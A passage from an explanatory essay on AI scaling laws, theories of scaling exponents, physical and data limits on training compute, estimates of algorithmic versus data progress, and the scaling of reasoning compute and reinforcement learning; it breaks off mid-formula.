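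To estimate how much compute an improvement requires, we also need to know E, the loss that scaling cannot remove. The original and corrected fits predict nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, 1.92 and 1.97, but they have different values of E, so the reducible loss is 0.23 in the original fit and 0.16 in the corrected one.

The problem gets worse for larger models. The corrected formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.05 for a well-balanced run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the standard error of the floor alone is 0.03. So the formula can't reliably show how much a company today can still gain from better text prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed a slight curve in their results that the formula does not capture, and they had only two comparable runs at large scale.

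### Why the exponent is so small

If the exponents for parameters and data were both 0.5, a would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take only 16 times the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues mention theoretical reasons to expect values near 0.5 in simpler settings, and urge researchers to look for methods that raise the exponents. Whether anyone can raise them depends on where they come from, and there are several theories about that.

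#### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that data vary in fewer ways than their raw format allows. A photograph of a face has millions of pixels, but most combinations of pixel values do not look like faces. The data's intrinsic dimension, d, is the number of independent ways in which realistic inputs can vary.

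If a network divides the realistic inputs into small regions and fits a straight-line approximation in each, halving the width of the regions takes 2^d times as many regions, and so about 2^d times as many parameters, where d is the number of dimensions along which the inputs vary. For a smooth function, the error is proportional to the square of the width, and the loss to the square of the error, so halving the width cuts the loss by a factor of 16. The exponent for parameters is therefore about 4/d. If d is 12, cutting the loss by a factor of 16 takes 4,096 times as many parameters.

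The theory explains how the resources needed for learning can grow polynomially and still be very large. For a fixed dimension d, they are a polynomial in the accuracy required, but the polynomial's degree grows with d. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the prediction in artificial tasks where they could choose the dimension, and also tested it on image classifiers and language models. It is hard to say how well the theory works for language, because Kaplan's exponent for parameters, 0.076, would imply about 53 dimensions, while the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348 would imply about 12. Most of that difference comes from how the two groups fitted their curves.

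*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) traces the exponents for both data and parameters to the same intrinsic dimension. In one experiment, merging a dataset's labels into broader categories left the exponent for data unchanged. This suggests that the networks were mostly learning the structure of the inputs, regardless of the labels. If so, improving at a different task on the same inputs would take a similar increase in data. The exponent could still change if a learning method found a simpler description of the data, and the paper proposes the exponent as a target for automated searches over network designs.

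#### Skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it uses most often. Suppose the skill ranked k is needed with frequency proportional to k^−1.35. Once the network has learned the first n skills, the loss from the rest is proportional to n^−0.35. Learning ten times as many skills then reduces the reducible loss to about 45 percent of its earlier value.

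To test the idea, they trained networks on a mixture of sparse parity problems, some far more common than others. The networks learned each problem quite suddenly, but at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with abrupt gains in particular abilities.

On this account, the exponent reflects how quickly skills become rare in the training data. Developers could change it by choosing data in which rare but valuable skills appear more often. The account also explains why late improvements take so much training, since a model has to process a lot of ordinary text to get enough examples of a rare skill.

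#### Crowded representations

Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore offered a third explanation in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025). A language model has to represent far more concepts than its internal vectors have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with one another. When the overlap is severe, the interference is inversely proportional to the model's width for a wide range of data. If developers increase depth and width together, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, and the loss falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.348.

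Better data would reduce this part of the loss only a little, because the exponent hardly depends on how common each concept is. A design that stored concepts with less interference might reduce it more. The three theories therefore differ on what would reduce the resources needed for improvement, and none has yet ruled out the others. Experiments on design have had mixed results. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing a transformer's depth and width while keeping its size fixed made very little difference, but Gundlach and colleagues found a larger exponent for transformers than for LSTMs.

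#### Choosing the data

In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) tried to improve the exponent for data. Most new examples in a large random dataset repeat what the network has already learned, so they ranked the examples by difficulty and discarded some before training. Keeping the hardest examples worked best when data was plentiful, and keeping the easiest worked best when it was scarce.

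"Beyond neural scaling laws: beating power law scaling via data pruning" examines what happens when training examples are ranked and the less useful ones are discarded. In a simplified mathematical model, it shows that error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, rather than as a power law, as long as the ranking is good and the share discarded rises as the dataset grows. In experiments, image classifiers also beat the power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, however, many ways of ranking examples worked poorly, and a method that needed little computation and no labels could discard only about 20 percent of the data without losing accuracy.

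A 20 percent saving is useful but small compared with the factors in the table. At an exponent of 0.178, spending the saved compute on more training would lower the reducible loss by about 4 percent. To change the exponent, developers would need a ranking that keeps improving as the dataset grows. For text, they would also have to distinguish difficult passages that are informative from those that are garbled. Still, the result shows that the power law depends on both the method and the data, so the amount of compute needed for intelligence is not fixed.

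### Steady returns or a rising bill

Supporters of scaling can describe these laws as a promise of steady progress, and few technologies improve so predictably with investment. At an exponent of 0.178, every tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining reducible loss, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening within the range they studied.

Critics can use the same formula to argue that the compute needed for further improvement rises without limit. Starting from Chinchilla, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.053, the second by 0.035 and the third by 0.023, and each requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

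Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) gave an early version of the second reading in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They argued from theory that improving performance by a factor of k takes at least k^4 times as much computation. Halving the error would then take at least 16 times as much, the same factor that exponents of 0.5 give. In published results on ImageNet, computation grew by closer to k^9, so halving the error took about 500 times as much. They warned that progress was becoming economically and environmentally unsustainable. Their figures compare papers that used different methods in different years, so they do not isolate the effect of compute. The warning about cost was reasonable, but it did not establish how much companies would be willing to pay.

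In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Toby Ord used the term "the scaling paradox" for the fact that models became much more capable even though huge increases in compute reduced their loss only a little. He pointed out that on Kaplan's graph, halving the loss took about a million times as much compute. That number exaggerates the difficulty, since part of the loss is irreducible, but even 50 or 1,000 times as much compute is a large increase for a halving.

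Small changes in loss can matter a great deal. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss per token is only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's, or 1.3 percent of the total. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, that difference makes the actual text more than 100 billion times as probable under Chinchilla as under Gopher. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023, more than a year later. Most tokens are easy for both models, so the gain may be concentrated in the few that require knowledge or reasoning.

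The comparison is imperfect because the two models also differed in some details of training, and MMLU is only one kind of test. More generally, Kaplan and colleagues suggested that smooth progress in loss may hide large changes in ability, just as the smooth growth of an economy doesn't reveal which technologies produced it. Porian and colleagues list the reliance on pretraining loss as a limitation of all this work.

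The scaling laws therefore predict the cost of a lower loss much better than its value. If each halving brought a smaller gain in ability than the last, the critics would be right, and the cost would soon exceed any benefit. But if removing the last part of the loss requires the rare and difficult skills that people value most, paying 50 or even 1,000 times more could make sense.

### How long the bill can be paid

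The next table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula to show what each halving would require. It starts from the Chinchilla model and assumes that developers keep the same method and the best balance between parameters and data.

| Reducible loss | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.157 (Chinchilla) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| 0.078 | 510 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 |
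| 0.039 | 3.8 trillion | 62 trillion | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 0.020 | 28 trillion | 410 trillion | 6.8 × 10^28 |

The largest run in Epoch's September 2025 estimate falls between the second and third rows. The last row is far outside the range of the original experiments, so it gives only a rough idea of the scale.

#### Power, chips and money

Epoch examined the physical limits in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Its central estimates of the largest possible training run by 2030 were:

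| Constraint | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiple of 5 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10^29 | 400 |
| Chip production | 9 × 10^29 | 1,800 |
| Data, including images and video | 2 × 10^30 | 4,000 |
| Delays in communication between chips | 3 × 10^31 | 60,000 |

These figures have wide ranges, often a factor of ten or more in each direction, and were estimated before much of the recent data-centre construction. Taken at face value, they make power the first limit. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from September 2025, they would reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP in mid-2029.

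Four hundred times more compute would cut the reducible loss by a factor of 2.9 at an exponent of 0.178, or 1.8 at an exponent of 0.1. The remaining growth in compute would therefore yield roughly one to one and a half more halvings of that loss from better text prediction alone. After that, compute could grow only as fast as the supply of power and chips, and each halving would take much longer.

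Training costs grow more slowly than training compute because computation gets cheaper as chips improve. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, it would pass $10 billion around 2030 and $100 billion two or three years later. Only a few companies or governments could pay that, and they would presumably want evidence that the previous model had been worth the money.

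#### Text

Developers may run out of human writing before they run out of power. In *Will We Run Out of Data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after allowing for quality and some repetition. They expected developers to have used all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032. Reaching the last row of the table of halvings would take 410 trillion tokens, more than their central estimate.

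Developers can get around the shortage by training on images and video, having models generate new text, or shifting compute to reinforcement learning. They can also train a larger model on the text they have, but the formula predicts less improvement from this. With unlimited parameters and 300 trillion tokens, the data term would still leave a reducible loss of about 0.01, and getting close to that would take far more compute than a balanced run. Developers can also train on the same text many times, but Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to runs that went through their data less than once, so it doesn't predict the effect of repetition.

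## How much past progress came from algorithms

A scaling law predicts how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, but only for a fixed method. Over the past decade, researchers have changed the design of networks, the way training adjusts their weights and the text they learn from. Each change that worked reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss. The more these changes contributed to progress so far, the stronger the argument from critics of scaling that ideas mattered more than hardware, and the weaker the case for buying more compute. The contribution of these changes is hard to measure, partly because some of the best ideas help only when developers use a lot of compute.

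### Measuring an algorithm in compute

The usual measure of algorithmic progress is the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an old method reaches a certain loss with 10^21 FLOP and a new one reaches it with 2.5 × 10^20, the gain is 4. Multiplying a model's training compute by the gain gives its effective compute, so a run of 10^21 FLOP with the new method counts as 4 × 10^21 with the old.

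Gundlach and colleagues write the gain from a new method as a function f(C), where C is the number of training operations. A model trained with the new method on C / f(C) operations performs as well as one trained with the old method on C operations. Most earlier studies assumed that f was constant.

Some kinds of progress barely show up when progress is measured in FLOP saved. FlashAttention, for example, makes attention use less time and energy on real chips without reducing the number of operations. Other techniques stop very large training runs from breaking down, but they seem to do little when tested on a small model that would have trained without trouble anyway.

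Algorithms have mattered about as much as hardware in several other parts of computer science. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which SAT solvers from 2019, running on computers from 1999, solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. In a survey of over 100 families of algorithms, 30 to 43 percent improved faster than hardware on problems of size one million, while many others hardly improved.

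### The first estimates

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made a well-known early estimate for neural networks in 2020. They re-implemented popular image classifiers and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. Because they kept the target at AlexNet's level, their estimate measures how much less compute newer methods needed to repeat an old result, not how much those methods helped at the frontier.

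For language models, Ho and colleagues used statistics instead of retraining. They gathered test results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard texts, including Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a version of Chinchilla's formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective every year:

L = A / (N·e^(gt))^α + B / (D·e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and data. They left out the irreducible loss, which they could not estimate precisely from their data. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, the compute needed for a fixed loss falls at the combined rate g + h. In their preferred fit, this compute halves every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

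At that rate, algorithmic efficiency would have grown about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58 percent of that growth. In a second calculation, which divided up the improvement in the models' predictions, compute accounted for 60 to 95 percent.

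Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They never observed a 22,000-fold gain in their data, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let a tiny model match a huge one. New methods and larger compute budgets also tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically. They also couldn't separate gains due to better algorithms from gains due to better training text.

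In 2025, Parker Whitfill pointed out a further problem. The formula treats all developers as having equally good software at any given date, but some have better methods, and those developers may also have the most compute. Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 paper, discusses the criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He accepts that progress may have been as much as nine times slower than his paper estimated, and calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

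### Looking for the inventions behind the number

If methods became 22,000 times more efficient, researchers should be able to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach and colleagues first looked for them using ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put older components back one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

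Most of the gains were small. A newer way of representing word order cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a better rule for turning the loss into corrections cut it by 1.67. The largest saving from a single component, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that rescales the network's internal numbers. Changing the schedule for slowing down learning made a difference of less than 5 percent.

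Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold total gain. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer directly with an LSTM, they measured a 7.9-fold gain. They suggest that the components of a modern system work well together, so an old part hurts performance more there than in its original system. Testing parts one by one therefore overstates what each contributed.

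Even with generous estimates from other studies for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), the total gain was about 76-fold, which left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

#### A gap that widens

They found a likely explanation by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The reducible loss fell as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and as C^−0.093 for modern transformers. At those exponents, halving the reducible loss takes about 31,000 times as much compute with an LSTM and about 1,700 times as much with a transformer. A transformer with components from around 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so the later components hardly changed the slope of the curve, although they shifted it slightly.

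The transformer's advantage therefore depends on where one measures it. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To reach 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. Extending both curves gives a gain of about 77 at the compute levels of 2017 and 352 at those of 2023, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Their full reconstruction for 2023 is:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
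|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All changes together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The first two changes are scale-dependent and make up 88 percent of the total. The estimate for the second comes from a calculation rather than an experiment. It assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it, but for many models nobody outside the company knows what balance the developers chose.

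#### How far to trust the reconstruction

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the extrapolation extends to tens of thousands of times more training compute than was tested. Over that range, small errors in the exponents change the total enormously. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. Under a less favourable way of varying the gap, it ranges from 17 to over 2 million. An earlier version of the paper, projecting to 2025, gave a total above 20,000, which still appears in essays about the work.

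The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so careful tuning might narrow the gap. On the other hand, Gundlach and colleagues may understate the gain from the mixture of experts, which they treat as a constant 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20 at 10^20. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but both found that it grows with compute.

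The exact total of 3,360 is therefore highly uncertain. The claim that one or two changes dominated is more reliable, because it held in every variation Gundlach and colleagues tried.

### A gain that grows with compute

An invented example shows what a difference in exponents does. Suppose that the reducible loss of an old method falls as C^−0.08 and that of a new one as C^−0.10, and that the two methods perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. To match a run of C operations with the new method, the old one needs

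10^18 × (C / 10^18)^(0.10/0.08)

The exponent is 1.25, so the gain is (C / 10^18)^0.25. It grows tenfold for every 10,000-fold increase in the compute spent on the new method:

| Compute used by the new method (FLOP) | Compute the old method would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 10^18 | 1 |
| 10^20 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 3.2 |
| 10^22 | 10^23 | 10 |
| 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 | 32 |
| 10^26 | 10^28 | 100 |

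Nobody invents anything between the first row and the last, but to a researcher who computed the gain every few years, algorithms would seem to improve at a steady exponential rate.

If a company moves from the old method at 10^18 FLOP to the new one at 10^22, its effective compute grows 100,000-fold, measured by what the old method would need. If it buys the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 10,000 and the algorithm a factor of 10. If it changes the method first, the change makes no difference at the time, and the compute then contributes the whole factor of 100,000. Both accounts are correct, so there is no single true division of the credit. The second calculation by Ho and colleagues averages over the possible orders, which is a reasonable way to share it.

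The contributions of algorithms and compute therefore can't be fully separated. The transformer would have been a minor improvement if compute budgets had stayed at the level of the small experiments, and LSTMs would have gained far less than transformers did from the budgets of 2023. This is close to what Sutton's essay predicts, since the winning method made the best use of growing compute. It also supports the critics on a point that matters to them, which is that the scaling exponent is not fixed. On this evidence, at least one new architecture has improved it.

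#### The choice of baseline

The measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. The series becomes about 63 percent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but shows no progress relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume a constant twofold gain over those. A forecaster can therefore correctly predict that efficiency will keep rising relative to some old method without learning whether next year's models will improve on this year's.

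Developers with small budgets have gained much less from the same inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have increased efficiency only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. Under Moore's law, computer power doubles roughly every two years, which is a 32-fold increase in a decade.

### Why recent estimates disagree

Later studies of language models have mostly reported faster progress, but their estimates vary widely. Progress is hard to measure partly because models soon master any given test, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, places models and tests on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Its main method implies that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold each year.

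*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, looks at models released from 2023 to 2025. It fits a trend line to those that reached some level of ability with less training compute than any earlier model. By this measure, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

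| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over an LSTM, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1 times | Not given as a yearly rate |
| Ho and colleagues | Predicting standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64, with updated data |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability across many tests | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI | Cheapest model to reach a known level, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 for the author's overall guess |

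If the compute needed to match a model falls 3-fold each year, it falls 27-fold over three years, compared with 216,000-fold if it falls 60-fold each year.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up. A developer who repeats someone else's result, unlike the first developer, knows that it is possible and can often train on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities for about 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. A company trying to build the most capable model has no better model to copy, so the rate of catching up is weak evidence of how fast its own compute needs are falling.

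The newer studies also include some of the benefit of training done after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues excluded. Companies publish little about how much compute this later training uses, so a study can count the improvement but miss some of the compute that produced it. Developers may also aim their training at well-known tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

Estimates of algorithmic progress from small samples can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed fell fivefold every month, it would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers. The two companies probably had software of different quality at the same time, as Whitfill's criticism would suggest.

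Even estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at three well-known estimates of progress, all a factor of about 3 or 4 per year and one of them a guess by Amodei, and argues that they describe three different things. Two are about the cost of training a model, and the third is about the cost of running one.

Ho's own best guess is that efficiency improves by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He believes progress is fast partly because gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model much newer than GPT-3 but trained with about the same compute, scores far higher on the MMLU exam questions. The gap implies efficiency gains of 2 to 5 times a year. But he is uneasy about his guess because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, and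 their designs do not look different enough to explain that.

### Better models or better text

One possible explanation is that the training text improved more than the algorithms did. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) and objected to calling all gains that compute doesn't explain "algorithmic progress". Developers once trained models on largely unprocessed web pages. They now filter the pages heavily, choose the mixture of subjects carefully and add text that other models have written for training.

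Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. They then trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because a model's loss depends on the text it has to predict and losses on different collections are therefore hard to compare.

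The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, with a trained classifier picking out text likely to improve a model. Changing only the text gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, while changing only the recipe, from GPT-2's to that of the openly documented model OLMo-2, gave 3.7.

Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 44 times, which is more than the combined gain, as in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues. Patel and Han report that the two kinds of improvement contributed almost independently to test scores, but contributions that add up in test scores don't necessarily multiply when measured in compute.

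There are good reasons not to apply the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 to the largest models. A small network can store little of what it reads, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected text. A large one can also learn from mediocre text, and Forethought's notes cite a paper which found that, with enough compute, the best policy is not to filter at all. Companies also train their models on so much text that strict filtering would force them to repeat passages dozens of times. The choice of tests also matters. The Pile, a collection rich in scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because the tests used ordinary English.

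Patel and Han also warn against concluding that work on models was unimportant. Much of it went into making bigger runs possible, by preventing numerical breakdowns and fitting the calculation into memory. An experiment that never exceeds 10^19 FLOP can't detect that benefit. The two studies are compatible because Gundlach and colleagues found a gain that grows with scale, while Patel and Han worked at scales where it would still be small and began after the transformer had replaced the LSTM. Data may well have been the main source of improvement at modest scale within the transformer era.

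Ho thinks data and scale-dependence were both important, and he is not sure either one alone can fully explain the rates people have measured. He notes that abilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependent algorithms can't easily do so.

Progress from better data does not clearly support either side. It requires neither more compute nor the new way of learning that LeCun and Sutskever want, though Amodei's list of inputs has included the quality and breadth of data from the start. Selecting better data also has a limit, since most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are subsets of the same archive of web pages. They did not test model-written text, which developers might use to get past that limit.

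### Progress with compute held fixed

If the supply of power and chips stops growing as fast as it has, further progress will depend on whether algorithms can keep improving without bigger training runs. Some improvements clearly don't need them. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports an experiment on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which three improvements that work at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x. It contrasts this with gains of 10x to 50x or more from changes that need a large scale, chiefly the transformer and designs derived from it.

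DeepSeek-V3 is his main example of progress under a shortage of compute. American export controls restricted the Chinese company's access to the best chips, and its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips. DeepSeek got its results through a mixture of experts, a more efficient form of attention and less precise arithmetic. The most useful of these techniques work best at scale, so although DeepSeek got more from a large compute budget than its rivals did, its results are not evidence that a small budget would have been enough. The 2.8 million hours also exclude the experiments that led to the final run.

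#### Finding an algorithm without testing it at scale

Researchers may need large experiments to recognise a good idea as well as to benefit from it. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, appeared in 2019. Researchers tried it mainly on small models, for which memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but much better at large scale. A laboratory without the compute for a large test would discard such algorithms.

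Davidson had earlier answered this kind of argument by saying that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few companies carry out the largest runs. Josephson replies that a leading company's "small" experiment may use hundreds of advanced chips, far more than most researchers have ever had. Both may be right. Companies may not need experiments as large as their biggest models, but they might not have made the same discoveries with the computers of ten years ago.

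Forethought's notes conclude from the same facts that past progress may be a less reliable guide to future progress. If different algorithms become useful at different scales, the methods available at today's scale may be much better or much worse than those of the past. Slow improvement at 10^18 FLOP would therefore not show that researchers working at 10^27 FLOP had little left to find.

#### How much scale-dependence inflates the record

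Davidson accepts that growing compute has made past algorithmic progress look faster than it would have been with compute fixed. He argues that the exaggeration is small, because he expects companies to compare each new method with a recent one, not with an LSTM. In another of his invented examples, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, so the 2026 methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of the larger budget, the company could train a model with the 2026 methods on only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain with compute held fixed is a factor of 2.5.

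In the example with exponents of 0.08 and 0.10, tripling the compute raises the gain by a factor of 1.3, which is also the ratio between Davidson's two figures, while a thousandfold increase raises it by a factor of 5.6. Comparing methods a year apart therefore removes most of the distortion from using an old baseline. But Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and his correction applies only to the value of algorithms that researchers have already found. It doesn't show whether they would have found as many with fixed compute.

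#### Replacing compute with research

Large numbers of AI systems doing research might make up for the lack of new chips by thinking harder about each experiment. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could then keep accelerating with compute and the number of human researchers fixed. Continued acceleration requires AI to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, and each unit of compute to do more and more work on the tasks that AI can already do.

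Greater efficiency and automating more tasks cannot replace each other. In his model, if AI could do only half of the tasks, even unlimited efficiency would raise research output at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. But automating more tasks with the same chips and no gain in efficiency only leaves fewer chips for each task.

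Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return, the number of times something doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both returns exceed 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress sustained itself in 49 percent of his simulations. His model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so the true chance is lower if extra researchers achieve little without extra chips to test their ideas on.

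Data could be a further obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages would slow such an acceleration but not stop it. Patel and Han credit the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with one reason for optimism, which is that many past improvements in data are of a kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever selection works best.

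The yearly gain in efficiency is the least certain number in all these calculations. In Tadepalli's simulations, it accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. Progress became self-sustaining in none of the runs with the slowest fifth of efficiency gains, compared with 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. AI companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing the comparison Davidson describes, in which they train a model with this year's methods on last year's compute.

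## Whether added compute brings skill at unfamiliar problems

Cheaper training does not resolve Chollet's complaint that models do well only on problems close to their training data. Since 2024, companies have used much of their extra compute outside pretraining, for reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check and for having models reason before they answer. Over the same period, scores have risen steeply on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It is less clear how much of that rise came from the extra compute.

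### Spending more on each answer

The simplest way to spend reasoning compute is to let a model try the same problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one correct solution 63 percent of the time. Researchers call this chance, averaged over a set of problems, pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. Repeated sampling resembles brute force, except that what the model has learned determines which candidates it tries.

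In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues measured how repeated attempts affect the share of problems a model solves. An openly available model fixed 15.9 percent of the software faults in a standard test with one attempt per problem, and 56 percent with 250 attempts. The share of problems solved often rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so each tenfold increase in attempts added about as much as the one before.

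This pattern makes sense if a test's problems vary widely in difficulty. A model needs about 100 attempts at a problem it solves one time in 100, and about 10,000 at one it solves one time in 10,000. If the test has similar numbers of problems at each level, every tenfold increase in attempts lets the model solve a similar number of additional problems. But someone or something still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A computer can do this for software by running tests, but no comparable check exists for a business plan.

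A model can also write one longer chain of reasoning, which lets it notice and correct its mistakes. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* reports that using 100 times as much reasoning compute commonly raises accuracy on hard tests from about 20 to 80 percent, or about 30 percentage points for every tenfold increase. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, improved at this rate on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and several OpenAI models did so on the first version of ARC-AGI. Accuracy cannot pass 100 percent, so this steady gain is presumably the middle of an S-shaped curve, and some models level off below 80 percent. A company also has to pay for reasoning compute with every answer, whereas it pays for training once.

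### Reinforcement learning and its ceilings

In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one right (1) or wrong (0). Each answer's weight in training is its mark minus the group's average. Suppose four answers are right, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the wrong ones less likely, with a weight of −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem one time in 10,000 would get a right answer in only about one group in 600. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally.

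Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how far such training can go. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. The share of answers that were right, R, followed an S-shaped curve:

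R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

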